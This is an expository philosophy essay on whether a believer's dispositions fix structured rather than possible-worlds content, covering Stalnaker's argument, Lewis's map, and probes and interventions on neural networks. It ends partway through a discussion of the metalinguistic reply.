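# Can a system's dispositions fix determinate structured content for its beliefs?

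## Structured content, unstructured content and dispositions

The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be the case. Two very different people who believe that the shop closes at six have beliefs with the same content. Philosophers disagree about how finely to distinguish contents.

Mia looks at a simple polygon (a closed figure whose straight sides do not cross) and comes to believe that it has three sides. She might instead have come to believe that it has three angles. Every simple polygon has as many angles as sides, so the two beliefs are true in exactly the same possible situations. The restriction to polygons is needed because three sticks laid end to end, with a gap where the figure should close, make three sides but only two angles. If Mia holds only one of these beliefs, something must determine which one it is, and it is hard to say what.

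A second pair is the belief that Ann is Ben's parent and the belief that Ben is Ann's child. Again, no possible situation makes one true and the other false. It is more tempting here than with the polygon to say that there is really one belief, worded in two ways, because anyone who understands both sentences sees at once that they must be both true or both false. In the polygon case the connection has to be learned, since a child can count sides before knowing what an angle is.

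The believer's dispositions might provide an answer. A disposition is a tendency to do a certain thing in certain circumstances. Salt, for example, has a disposition to dissolve in water even while it is dry. Philosophers disagree about whether facts of this kind can settle which of two such beliefs a person, an animal or a machine has.

### Contents as sets of possible worlds

Most philosophers now describe belief as a propositional attitude, a state of taking some stance towards a proposition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses and what is, in the first instance, true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. One person can believe a proposition that another doubts and a third hopes for.

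This leaves open what sort of thing a proposition is. One answer uses possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. Two sentences or beliefs are truth-conditionally equivalent when they are true in exactly the same possible worlds; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) uses "necessarily equivalent" for the same relation. A belief's unstructured content is the set of worlds in which the belief is true. On this view, to believe something is to divide the possible worlds into those that fit the belief and those that do not. Some writers instead use a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each world, which carries the same information.

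The idea grew out of work in the late 1950s and the 1960s, when logicians developed a theory of necessity and possibility using possible worlds, as Jeffrey King recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions*. Since they needed the worlds anyway, they could build propositions out of them, and many thought this clarified a notion that had been mysterious.

If contents are sets of worlds, Mia's two beliefs have the same content, because her figure has three sides in exactly the worlds where it has three angles. The set has no internal structure from which anyone could recover the property of having sides or the property of having angles. There is then no question of what selects one belief over the other, because there is only one content. Robert Stalnaker, the best-known defender of unstructured content, argues for this view from the role of belief in disposing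 people to act.

The problem with unstructured content is clearest for necessary truths. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are both true in every world, so on this view they have the same content, and whoever believes that 1 + 1 = 2 thereby believes that there is no greatest natural number. Many philosophers think this refutes the view, but others still defend it, and *Unstructured Content* (Oxford University Press, 2025) contains essays from both sides. The beliefs about the polygon and about Ann and Ben are contingent (the figure could have been a square, and Ann could have had no children), so they raise the problem of equivalent contents without the special difficulties of mathematics.

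### Contents with parts

The rival view is that a proposition has constituents in a definite arrangement. The arrangement matters as much as the constituents, since "Jason loves Patti" and "Patti loves Jason" have the same constituents but can differ in truth. *Propositions* (Crawford, 2005) describes the possible-worlds theory alongside two structured theories, one derived from Bertrand Russell and the other from Gottlob Frege.

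For a Russellian, the constituents are the objects, properties and relations the belief is about. For a Fregean, they are senses, or modes of presentation, which are ways of thinking of those things and which many writers now call "concepts". In a letter to Russell, Frege denied that Mont Blanc, with its snowfields, was part of the thought that Mont Blanc is more than 4,000 metres high. Russell replied that it was, in spite of its snowfields. Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, so a Russellian who takes a name to contribute only its bearer holds that "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" and "Samuel Clemens is Samuel Clemens" express the same proposition, and so the same belief content. A Fregean holds that they express different propositions, since the names may go with different ways of thinking of the man.

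In the table below, *f* is Mia's figure, *a* is Ann, *b* is Ben, and s(…) stands for a way of thinking of whatever is in the brackets.

| Belief | Unstructured | Russellian | Fregean |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* has three sides | {w : *f* has three sides in w} | ⟨⟨*f*⟩, THREE-SIDED⟩ | ⟨⟨s(*f*)⟩, s(THREE-SIDED)⟩ |
| *f* has three angles | the same set | ⟨⟨*f*⟩, THREE-ANGLED⟩ | ⟨⟨s(*f*)⟩, s(THREE-ANGLED)⟩ |
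| Ann is Ben's parent | {w : Ann is a parent of Ben in w} | ⟨⟨*a*, *b*⟩, PARENT-OF⟩ | ⟨⟨s(*a*), s(*b*)⟩, s(PARENT-OF)⟩ |
| Ben is Ann's child | the same set | ⟨⟨*b*, *a*⟩, CHILD-OF⟩ | ⟨⟨s(*b*), s(*a*)⟩, s(CHILD-OF)⟩ |

The brackets are a convenience, and some differences between bracketed formulas mark no difference in content. ⟨THREE-SIDED, ⟨*f*⟩⟩ would work as well as the formula in the table, and it would be odd to ask which of the two Mia believes. Andrew Bacon draws propositions as diagrams with holes for the objects to fill. He compares asking whether a relation comes before or after its objects to asking whether California is east or west of Sacramento. Ostertag goes further in *Structured propositions and the logical form of predication*, arguing that none of the sequences proposed for the proposition that Brutus stabbed Caesar is adequate without a controversial assumption about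 nonsymmetrical relations, such as parenthood, which can hold in one direction and fail in the other.

Candidates are structured contents that someone might assign to the same belief. They have the same truth conditions but differ in their constituents or in how those constituents are arranged. The number of candidates depends on the theory, and a structured theory need not yield two for either example.

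Some philosophers hold that properties are identical if, necessarily, whatever has either one has the other. Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, calls this the modal theory of properties. Among simple polygons, being three-sided and being three-angled meet this condition. A Russellian who accepts the theory, and who treats "has three sides" as contributing a single property, will therefore find the same content in the first two rows of the table. In a well-known argument against the theory, Elliott Sober described a machine whose output is due to the fact that a thing is a triangle and not to the fact that it is a trilateral, and concluded that these are two facts. Marshall replies that the argument fails. The Russellian can also distinguish the contents without rejecting the modal theory, by dividing the predicate. If the number three and the relation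 of being a side of something are separate constituents, the contents differ because no side of the figure is one of its angles.

The threat has a different source in the case of Ann and Ben. PARENT-OF and CHILD-OF hold of the same two people in opposite orders. A philosopher who thinks these are a single relation, which English can describe from either end, will say that the last two rows contain one Russellian content written twice. A Fregean can still distinguish two ways of thinking of the relation, one from the parent's end and one from the child's.

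Fregean contents and their relatives can also be more fine-grained than anyone would want. Peter Hanks identifies propositions with types of mental or linguistic act. On his theory there is one proposition for referring to Hillary Clinton by name and predicating eloquence of her, another for doing so while thinking of her as a former first lady, and, as King notes, another for doing so while drawing a round square. All are true in the same worlds. Whatever determines a belief's content has to rule out more alternatives when contents are this fine-grained.

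### Content, vehicle and report

Mia's belief has a content and a vehicle, which is the brain state that carries the content. Someone else may report the belief with the sentence "Mia believes that the figure has three sides". The content, the vehicle and the report can each have parts, and much confusion comes from assuming that one has the same parts as another.

The structure of a belief report is easy to mistake for evidence that the belief itself is structured. A driver's manual explains a dashboard warning light with a sentence that has words for oil and pressure, though no part of the light stands for either. Similarly, a cat owner who says that the cat believes its dish is empty has chosen "empty" over "without food in it", but nothing in the cat has to correspond to that choice. Reports may also differ in how finely they distinguish beliefs. Max Cresswell held that "that" in a belief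 report is ambiguous, so a report sometimes concerns only the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true and sometimes concerns something more fine-grained.

The vehicle needs more care because its structure is at least a fact about the believer. Suppose an animal has one internal state whose function is to indicate that it is raining, and another whose function is to indicate that it is raining and cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief describes such a case, in which the two states have nothing in common except what they indicate, so neither contains the other as a part. Jerry Fodor thought that the vehicles of human beliefs, by contrast, are sentences in an inner language, with parts that recur from one belief to the next. Other philosophers propose that the vehicles are more like maps, where moving one mountain changes its distance from everything else at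 once.

Someone could agree with Fodor about the vehicles and still hold that the content of each inner sentence is a set of worlds. This position accepts what Bacon (2023), in *A Theory of Structured Propositions*, calls representational structuralism, the view that sentences, thoughts and concepts have structure. It rejects metaphysical structuralism, the view that the propositions, properties and individuals they concern have structure. Evidence for representational structuralism supports metaphysical structuralism only given a further argument, which anyone who infers structured content from structured brain states needs to provide.

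### Which dispositions count

An outward disposition is a tendency to respond to certain inputs with certain actions or words. Traditional dispositionalists held that belief consists in such dispositions. On their view, to believe that the figure has three sides is to be disposed to assent when someone says so, to show surprise if it turns out to have four, and to rely on its having three when making plans. Evidence for a belief has to come from a whole pattern of behaviour, because any single act also depends on what else the person believes and wants. For example, a person who thinks it will rain but likes getting wet leaves the umbrella at home.

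Many of Mia's dispositions are the same whichever belief she has. She will put the card with the other triangles and pick the tile that fits the triangular hole. Her answers to questions may distinguish the two beliefs. She says "three" at once when asked how many sides there are, but may hesitate when asked how many angles. However, a defender of unstructured content can attribute the hesitation to her grasp of the word "angle", and a pigeon trained to peck at triangles gives no verbal evidence.

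An inner disposition is a tendency of one internal state to produce or change another. For example, Mia's belief might lead her directly to the thought that the figure has an odd number of sides, but to thoughts about its angles only through a rule she learned at school. This would be a fact about how her states are connected, and she may never act on it. Later dispositionalists, whom the encyclopedia entry calls liberal, count some facts of this sort, including tendencies to feel surprise as well as to show it, and to draw conclusions in private. Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, likewise count a belief's effects on other mental states. Inner dispositions also include what would happen if an experimenter directly altered a state, though with human believers this is mostly a thought experiment.

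A system's outward dispositions may therefore fit two candidate contents for a belief, even when its outward and inner dispositions together fit only one. Philosophers who disagree about whether dispositions fix determinate structured content sometimes disagree only about whether inner dispositions count.

### Hidden facts and missing facts

Content is determinate when some fact makes one candidate correct and the others incorrect. If every test so far fits both candidates, there may be an undiscovered fact of this kind, or there may be none. A lack of evidence that decides between them does not by itself show that content is indeterminate.

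The encyclopedia entry describes an imaginary case in which Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States, and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. His actual and potential behaviour is that of an ordinary human being, but nobody knows what is inside his head. For a philosopher who thinks that beliefs are inner representations, there is a fact about the contents of Rudolfo's beliefs that can't be read off his behaviour, though opening his head might reveal it. For Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, by contrast, to have beliefs is to behave in a way that an interpreter can make sense of by ascribing beliefs and desires. On this view, if two incompatible interpretations fit all actual and potential behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct.

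The inference from "no test distinguishes the two candidate contents" to "there is no fact about which one the believer has" thus needs a premise about what belief consists in. If belief consists wholly in outward dispositions, and these fit both candidates equally well, then there is no further fact to settle which is correct. Without that premise, the equal fit shows only that outward tests can't settle the question. A defender of unstructured content can instead reply that the believer has a determinate content, which both candidates describe.

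### What a neural network is

Researchers can inspect the inside of an artificial neural network, so the question about inner dispositions becomes a practical one. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The results are called activations, and they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

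A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. In the main phase of training, an algorithm goes through an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly comparing these probabilities with the actual next word and adjusting the network's weights to make that word more probable. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To produce a paragraph, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model's outward dispositions are its tendencies to produce certain words after certain others. Its inner dispositions include how activations in one layer affect activations in later ones.

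Researchers who study these inner workings speak of "features", a word that has been used ambiguously. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, shows that two influential papers, one from 2020 and one from 2022, use it both for things inside the network, such as a unit that detects curves, and for things in the picture, such as the curves. The essay separates the two uses by distinguishing a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. As a vehicle, a feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that researchers treat as one unit of representation, and what it represents, if anything, is a separate question.

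A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a network's activations. For example, they might show a network thousands of drawings, record its activations for each, and train the probe to tell three-sided figures from the rest. If the probe then does well on new drawings, the activations carry that information in a form the probe can use. But if all the drawings are of simple polygons, the labels "three-sided" and "three-angled" apply to exactly the same drawings, so training with either label would produce the same probe.

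An intervention deliberately changes a network's activations or weights to see the effect. A researcher might push the activations along the direction the probe found and ask the network about the figure again. If its answers about sides changed but its answers about angles did not, that would reveal a kind of inner disposition that the probe's success could not.

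## The argument from dispositions to unstructured content

Robert Stalnaker's argument for unstructured content grew out of an older question, how a physical thing such as a brain can represent anything. In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker (1984) contrasted a "linguistic" approach to this question with a "pragmatic" one. On the linguistic approach, thoughts have contents much as sentences do. On the pragmatic approach, a state has its content because of how it guides action and how it depends on the believer's surroundings. Stalnaker wanted an explanation that did not assume meanings, concepts or anything else that already represents. A philosopher could try to make ways of thinking acceptable in such an explanation by identifying them with expressions in an inner language. But Stanley points out in *"Assertion" and Intentionality* that the everyday practice of saying what people believe would then depend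 on the truth of a contested hypothesis about the brain.

### Belief as a guide to action and as a sign

Stalnaker defined belief and desire together. A person desires something if she tends to act in ways that would bring it about if her beliefs were true. She believes something if she tends to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if it and her other beliefs were true. Neither definition works alone. If Mia is playing a sorting game and drops her card into the box for triangles, she may want to win and believe the card shows a triangle, or want to lose and believe it shows a square.

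This definition uses the content of a belief only in supposing that the belief is true. The acts that would get Mia what she wants if the figure had three sides are those that succeed in the worlds where it has three sides. It has three angles in exactly the same worlds, so the same acts would get her what she wants if it had three angles. By this definition, if Mia has either belief, she has the other.

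Dispositions to act also leave too much undetermined, because almost any belief will fit a person's behaviour if one is free to adjust her desires, as Stalnaker (2004) observed in *Lewis on Intentionality*. His account therefore includes a condition on how belief states come about. The rings of a tree indicate its age, because under normal conditions a tree has forty rings only if it is forty years old. Stalnaker holds that beliefs indicate things in a similar sense. Under optimal conditions, the believer is in the state only if a certain thing is so, and she is in it because that thing is so or because of something that entails it. Beliefs can be false because conditions are not always optimal. In bad light, Mia may be in the state that normally goes with triangles when the figure in front of her is a kite with one very blunt corner.

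The "only if" part of this condition holds equally for equivalent contents, because a state that occurs only when the figure has three sides occurs only when it has three angles. Yablo (2011), in *Attitudes, the Pragmatic Theory*, makes the same point in terms of covariation. If beliefs get their contents from the external conditions they vary with, necessarily equivalent conditions can't give them different contents, because whatever varies with one varies with the other.

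The "because" part is less straightforward. If Mia ran a finger along each side and never attended to the corners, it is natural to say that her state came about because of the sides. Stanley suggests that Stalnaker must be treating facts as coarse-grained, so that the figure's having three sides and its having three angles are one fact with one set of effects. That would be a large assumption, since it is disputed whether Sober's machine responds to one of these and not the other. But the definition may not require it. Under the definition, a state indicates something if it is due to anything that entails that thing. The figure's having three sides entails its having three angles, so a state due to the sides also indicates the angles, however finely one distinguishes facts.

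The phrase about entailment lets the account allow, as it should, that Mia can believe that there is a shape on the card because there is a triangle on it. But it means that whatever indicates that the figure has three sides also indicates everything that follows from this, including every truth of mathematics. Stalnaker therefore has to explain how anyone ever fails to believe what follows from her beliefs (the "problem of deduction"). Someone who removed the phrase to avoid this result would have to decide after all whether the figure's having three sides and its having three angles are two causes or one.

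### The argument in steps

The argument from these definitions to unstructured content has three premises.

1. A belief's content depends only on how the belief disposes the believer to act and on what her state indicates under normal conditions.
2. If two candidate contents are truth-conditionally equivalent, they predict the same actions, whatever the believer desires.
3. If two candidate contents are truth-conditionally equivalent, any state that indicates one of them indicates the other.
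4. So nothing on which content depends selects one candidate over the other.
5. So the content of the belief is what the candidates have in common, the set of worlds in which they are true.

The step from 4 to 5 needs some defence, because a philosopher could accept 4 and conclude that the belief has a structured content although there is no fact about which one it has. Stalnaker concludes instead that the structure is not part of the content. In *Inquiry*, he argues that people who deliberate or investigate have to distinguish between possibilities and represent them in some way, but that no particular way is essential. He counts the way of representing them as form, not content, so two agents might store their beliefs in radically different forms and still believe the same things.

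Decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, provides a derivation of the second premise. Credence is degree of belief, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that Mia spreads her credence over possible worlds, giving each world *w* an amount Cr(*w*), and that these amounts add up to 1. Let *u*(*a*, *w*) be the value to her of doing act *a* in world *w*. The expected utility of the act is the average of these values, weighted by her credences:

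EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*w*) × *u*(*a*, *w*), summed over all the worlds.

A rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility. Her credence in a content is the sum of her credences in the worlds where that content is true.

Mia has glimpsed a figure and has credence 0.6 that it is a triangle. A bet on its being a triangle is worth 10 to her if it is one and −4 if it is not, while declining the bet is worth 0. The expected utility of betting is

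0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−4) = 6 − 1.6 = 4.4,

so she bets. If an observer describes the 0.6 as her credence that the figure has three sides, it is a sum over the worlds in which it has three sides. If the observer describes it as her credence that the figure has three angles, the sum runs over the same worlds and is again 0.6, and the bet is again worth 4.4. The numbers make no difference to the result. Credences and utilities both attach to worlds in this formula, so redescribing the worlds can't change the expected utility of any act.

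The same arithmetic shows why the first premise has to include indication as well as action. Suppose another agent has credence 0.2 that the figure is a triangle and values the two outcomes at 30 and −2. She also values the bet at 4.4 (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 2). Like Mia, she would take the bet, and she would give it up for anything certain to be worth more than 4.4. But Mia thinks the figure is probably a triangle, and this agent thinks it probably isn't. Observing more of their choices would help to distinguish them only given assumptions about what they want. Their states may also respond differently to triangles, which is the kind of fact that Stalnaker's indication condition covers. By the third premise, though, no such fact will favour attributing a belief about three sides over one about three angles.

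The derivation depends on attaching credence to worlds. A structured theorist can attach credence to structured contents instead. Mia may then have credence 0.6 that the figure has three sides but only 0.5 that it has three angles, because she hasn't connected the two. A bet worth 10 to her if the figure has three angles and −4 otherwise would have an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. She would prefer a bet on three sides with the same stakes, which would have an expected utility of 4.4. This preference is a mistake, since the two bets have the same payoff in every possible world, but a person could make it. The derivation shows that the second premise holds for agents whose credences are already spread over worlds, but it gives no reason to think that people are such agents.

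Stalnaker knew of apparent counterexamples to the possible-worlds definition. He wrote that they would show it had missed the mark if he had proposed it merely to systematise intuitions about what people believe. But he thought he had an independent argument for it, based on the most promising account of how physical beings represent, so he looked for other explanations of the examples. This is a reasonable way to treat intuitions about which belief reports sound true. It is less effective as a defence of the second premise, which is a claim about what people are disposed to do. If people regularly act in ways that distinguish equivalent contents, their behaviour is evidence against the argument itself.

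### Lewis's map

David Lewis arrived at a related view. In *On the Plurality of Worlds*, Lewis (1986) argued that other possible worlds are as real as this one, largely because they are so useful to philosophers. Bricker (2014), in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*, lists the analysis of belief among the uses that Lewis surveys. Lewis's best-known image of belief comes from a later essay, *Reduction of Mind*. Lewis asks us to suppose that, according to a piece of paper, the suburb of Collingwood is east of the suburb of Fitzroy. If the paper is covered with sentences, one may be able to cut out a snippet that gives only this information, but if it is a map, any snippet that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy will also show other things, such as the suburbs' sizes and shapes.

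Frank Ramsey called beliefs a map by which we steer. If he was right, Lewis said, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", and people have beliefs the way they have the blues or the mumps. Lewis held that folk psychology, our ordinary understanding of the mind, leaves open whether belief is map-like, and he did not claim to know that it is.

Both the triangle and the family example fit the view that beliefs are like maps. If Mia's inner map includes a drawing of her triangle, drawing the three sides also drew the three angles, and no part of the drawing contains all the sides but none of the angles. A family tree is also a kind of map, on which a single line from Ann down to Ben records both that she is his parent and that he is her child. A believer with such a map could do everything we expect of someone who believes that Ann is Ben's parent, though nothing on the map favours that wording over "Ben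 is Ann's child".

Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, doubt that a map could represent everything people believe. They ask what property of a map would correspond to the belief that sugar would dissolve if you put it in this coffee, or that Sam believes that Cathy said that Dave hoped she would win. They also argue that some thoughts must have a single, exact content, because the sentence "San Francisco is north of Los Angeles" has one and understanding a sentence generally involves having a thought with the same content.

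The question about sugar and Sam is a serious difficulty for maps as vehicles, but less so for sets of worlds as contents. There is a set of worlds in which Sam has the belief about Cathy and Dave, whether or not anyone could draw a map of it. Even if people have single thoughts with exact contents, those contents could be unstructured. Stalnaker, who shares Lewis's doubts about an inner language, thinks for a similar reason that Lewis was wrong about the plural "beliefs". The word refers to the propositions a person believes, and a single map can determine many of them.

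Lewis's own account, which does not depend on the map, assigns content primarily to the whole system of a person's beliefs and desires. The system's content is whatever best makes sense of the behaviour it tends to cause. Reasonableness is part of what makes a state a belief or a desire, and Lewis called this "constitutive rationality". It limits what a person can want for its own sake (a basic craving for a saucer of mud would make no sense) and what she can find credible before she has evidence. These limits exclude many odd pairings of belief and desire that behaviour alone would permit. But they do not help to choose between sides and angles, because both candidates are paired with the same desires and the same evidence.

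Lewis thought that sets of worlds were too coarse in one respect that matters for action. If Ann has lost her memory, she may learn from a newspaper that Ann is Ben's parent without realising that she herself is, and then she will not collect him from school. According to Lewis, Ann fails to ascribe to herself the property of being Ben's parent. He came to treat all belief as ascribing a property to oneself. To believe that square pegs don't fit round holes, for instance, is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where they don't. Since Lewis also treated a property as a set of possible individuals, this makes contents finer without giving them parts. It doesn't distinguish sides from angles, because anyone with a three-sided polygon in front of her has a three-angled one in front of her.

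### What a belief report measures

The sentence that reports Mia's belief has parts even if the content of her belief has none, so Stalnaker needs to explain what the parts are for. *Mental Content and Linguistic Form* (Stalnaker 1990) defends applying the standard approach in truth-conditional semantics to belief reports. On this approach, the structure of a sentence provides a recipe for determining its content. The words "the figure has three sides" determine a set of worlds, much as "3 × 4" determines the number twelve. "6 + 6" determines the same number, and the number itself has the structure of neither expression.

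Stalnaker then asked what more a speaker could be claiming about a believer if belief reports conveyed the recipe for determining a content as well as the content itself. Perhaps the speaker would be claiming that the believer stores the information in the form of the sentence. Stalnaker objected with the example of Angus, who says without hesitation that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London and plans his journeys accordingly. Angus may consult a mental map, or he may store the distances in an inner code unlike English. No one who discovered either of these things would say that he had never had the belief.

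A comparison with measurement supports the same conclusion. "The bag weighs 1 kilogram" relates a bag of sugar to the number one, but there is no number in the bag, and someone who uses pounds would relate the same bag to 2.2. According to Crane's *An Alleged Analogy between Numbers and Propositions* (1990), Stalnaker, Paul Churchland and Hartry Field all compared attributing beliefs to measuring physical quantities, and Donald Davidson made a similar comparison with sentences in the place of numbers. Robert Matthews later developed the idea at book length in *The Measure of Mind*. In Stalnaker's version, a proposition picks out one property of a person from a family of such properties, as a number picks out one weight from all possible weights.

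Some features of the numbers we assign to weights reflect the weights themselves, and others come from the choice of unit. A two-kilogram bag of sugar is twice as heavy as a one-kilogram bag, and the ratio is the same in pounds. But the lighter bag's weight is a whole number in kilograms and a fraction in pounds only because of the units. It is easier to make a mistake about this with temperature. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, and the ratio changes when the temperatures are converted to 68 °F and 50 °F.

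If that-clauses work in this way, the belief itself has only the features that all adequate clauses for reporting it share. Replacing "three sides" with "three angles" preserves the truth conditions of Mia's belief but removes the reference to sides. But a structured theorist will deny that both clauses are adequate. For her, reporting Mia's belief with "three angles" is a wrong measurement, like saying that the bag of sugar weighs three kilograms. The comparison with measurement explains how a report could have structure that the belief lacks, but it does not show that the difference between sides and angles is structure of this kind.

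Crane thinks the comparison fails for propositions in any case. A weight has different numbers in different units, and no one number is the right one. Sentences are similar, since an English speaker can classify Alf's belief with "Snow is white" and a French speaker with "La neige est blanche". But propositions have no such units. Crane argues that if a belief were related to a different proposition, it would be a different belief, because beliefs are standardly individuated by their truth conditions, which the proposition gives.

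Crane's objection has force against its target, the suggestion that belief is not really a relation to a proposition. It is much less helpful to someone who wants to attribute one candidate content to Mia rather than another, because the candidates have the same truth conditions and so share what Crane shows to be essential to her belief. He also does not undermine the comparison with sentences, which is enough to support the point that the words of a report may owe some of their structure to the reporter's language.

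### Is the choice of structure arbitrary?

Anyone who holds that contents are structured has to say which structure they have. Stalnaker asked at what level of abstraction to look for it, and whether sentences with different surface structures might share one. The choice can look arbitrary for the content that Ann is Ben's parent, because nothing about the family favours one structure over another. A theorist can put the parent first and use PARENT-OF, or put the child first and use CHILD-OF. She could also say that Ann has the property of being a parent of Ben, or that Ben has the property of having Ann as a parent.

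The objection resembles one that Paul Benacerraf raised in 1965 against identifying numbers with sets. Several different sets could be chosen as the number two, and arithmetic works equally well with each, so Benacerraf concluded that the number is none of them. By parallel reasoning, the proposition about Ann and Ben is none of the ordered structures.

Part of this charge is easy to answer. The order in which a formula lists its items is a convention of notation, as Bacon's diagrams illustrate. The defender of unstructured content relies on conventions too, since the set of worlds that don't fit a belief divides the worlds in the same way as the set of worlds that do. Stalnaker later wrote that a set of possible situations can "model" a proposition, which doesn't require him to prefer one convention to another. A structured theorist can likewise say that her sequences model propositions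 without being identical to them.

The choice between PARENT-OF and CHILD-OF is harder to dismiss as a matter of notation. A theorist can do so by treating them as one relation, but she then accepts the coarse verdict about Ann and Ben. A theorist who finds two contents there, whether Russellian or Fregean, needs something about the believer to determine which one is believed, and an inner family tree would not determine this.

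The polygon case differs in this respect because sides and angles are different features of the figure, so a theorist who distinguishes the two contents is doing more than choosing where to begin in describing one relation. The charge of arbitrariness is therefore much stronger against fine distinctions in the parent/child example than in the sides/angles example. Someone could well accept structured contents while holding that there is only one such content to believe about Ann and Ben.

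### Actions that seem to distinguish the candidates

A structured theorist can reject the first premise of Stalnaker's argument by arguing that the causal organisation of a believer's inner states also helps to fix content. Even if she accepts that premise, she can challenge the second, which covers all actions, including speech. It therefore covers Mia's prompt answer about sides and her hesitation about angles. If the belief that the figure has three angles would have made her equally prompt about both, the candidates predict different actions and the second premise is false.

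The difference can also show up in nonverbal behavior. Suppose Mia has counted three sides on a wooden frame and goes to the storeroom for metal braces, one for each corner. She wants to make a single trip and carry no more than she needs. Bringing exactly three would satisfy her desires in every world where the frame has three sides. But she has not thought about how many corners it has, so she comes back with a handful.

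Stalnaker considered the idea that someone believes one thing and not its equivalent because they are disposed to assent to one sentence and not another. He found this more promising than the idea that the believer stores the sentence, but objected that it would leave creatures without language with no beliefs. Davidson was willing to accept a consequence of this kind, since he thought we have the concept of belief only from its role in interpreting speech.

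Stalnaker's counterexample is a species of solitary Martians who hatch long after their parents have died and never meet another of their kind. They calculate and experiment, but they never communicate or write anything down. One of them might have worked out that seventeen is prime but not yet that the angles of a triangle add up to a straight angle. The two truths are equivalent because both are necessary, but the Martian's grasp of only one has nothing to do with what it is disposed to say. The example counts against the view that speech selects a content. It also challenges the second premise, since a Martian would presumably act on the result it had and not on the one it lacked.

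Stalnaker replies that someone in this position lacks information about representations. If Mia knew which worlds make the sentence "The figure has three sides" true, and which worlds make "The figure has three angles" true, she would know that they were the same worlds. She doesn't know this, so she has failed to grasp something about the content of at least one of the sentences. Her prompt answer shows a belief about the figure together with a belief about the word "sides", and her hesitation shows that she lacks the corresponding belief about the word "angles". Words could have meant something else, so these beliefs about words are true in different sets of worlds. The two responses therefore correspond to different unstructured contents, and the case doesn't refute the second premise.

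For the Martian, the missing information would have to be about its own inner representations. Stalnaker allowed for beliefs about those too, and he might say the same of Mia and her braces. It remains open whether people like Mia have such beliefs or whether the only reason to attribute them is to save the premise.

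## How one can believe one of two equivalent things and not the other

People often accept one of two equivalent sentences while doubting the other. Someone can believe that the Pope will arrive in a fortnight without believing that he will arrive in a couple of weeks (an example from Yablo's lecture notes), perhaps because she thinks a fortnight is ten days. A schoolchild can be sure that 17 is prime and have no idea whether 37 times 41 is 1,517. If contents are sets of worlds, these two necessary truths have the same content, so the child seems both to believe it and not to believe it.

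Yablo presents the conflict as four assumptions that can't all be true: (1) belief is a relation between a person and a proposition; (2) propositions true in the same worlds are identical; (3) the two sentences are true in the same worlds; and (4) a person can believe what one sentence expresses while doubting what the other expresses. Frege rejected (2). Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames reject (4), insisting that anyone who believes what one expresses believes what the other expresses, whatever she says. Mark Crimmins and John Perry reject (1), holding that belief relates a person to an inner state as well as a content. Stalnaker rejects only (3), which he thinks is false in the context of a belief report.

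### From equivalence to omniscience

If contents are sets of worlds, the problem affects many more cases than odd pairs of sentences. Speaks (2007) gives a short derivation in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*.

1. Suppose that P entails Q, so that Q is true in every world where P is true.
2. Then P is true in exactly the same worlds as the conjunction "P and Q".
3. So anyone who believes P believes "P and Q", because they are one content.
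4. Anyone who believes a conjunction believes each half of it.
5. So anyone who believes P believes Q.

If people believe everything their beliefs entail, anyone who believes anything believes every mathematical truth, because every content entails every necessary truth. A necessary falsehood entails everything, so anyone who believed one would believe every proposition. Nobody believes every proposition, so it would follow that nobody has ever held a false mathematical belief. Philosophers call someone who believes everything her beliefs entail logically omniscient. The problem of deduction then includes explaining what anyone gains by working out something she already believed.

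The problem also affects ordinary contingent beliefs. *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (Hoek 2024, in *Unstructured Content*) describes Joe, who believes that a box contains thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs. Joe hasn't done the multiplication, so he can be perfectly sensible without believing that the box contains 156 eggs. By contrast, an ideally rational agent would have no reason to buy a calculator and would know how to solve a Rubik's cube on seeing it.

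Only the fourth step in the derivation is about psychology, and it is hard to deny. Someone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped surely believes that tigers are striped. Hoek concludes that one must stop treating equivalent contents alike, deny the fourth step, or accept omniscience.

### Ignorance about words

Stalnaker replies that Mia hesitates because she lacks information about words. Philosophers call this the metalinguistic reply, and it is clearly right about the fortnight case. Yablo explains how Stalnaker extends the idea to reports about planets. Suppose O'Leary sees Venus in the evening and takes it for Mars. "Hesperus" names Venus, so "Hesperus is Mars" and "Hesperus is Mercury" are both false in every world. Taken at face value, they have the same content, the empty set. But we can also ask what each sentence would mean if we uttered it in a world that was the way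 O'Leary takes ours to be. In such a world, "Hesperus" would name whatever planet appeared in the evening. "Hesperus is Mars" then corresponds to the worlds where that planet is Mars, and "Hesperus is Mercury" to the worlds where it is Mercury. O'Leary's beliefs fit only the first set.

The same method can give mathematical belief reports contingent content. On this view, a person who doubts Fermat's last theorem doubts that a certain sentence is true.

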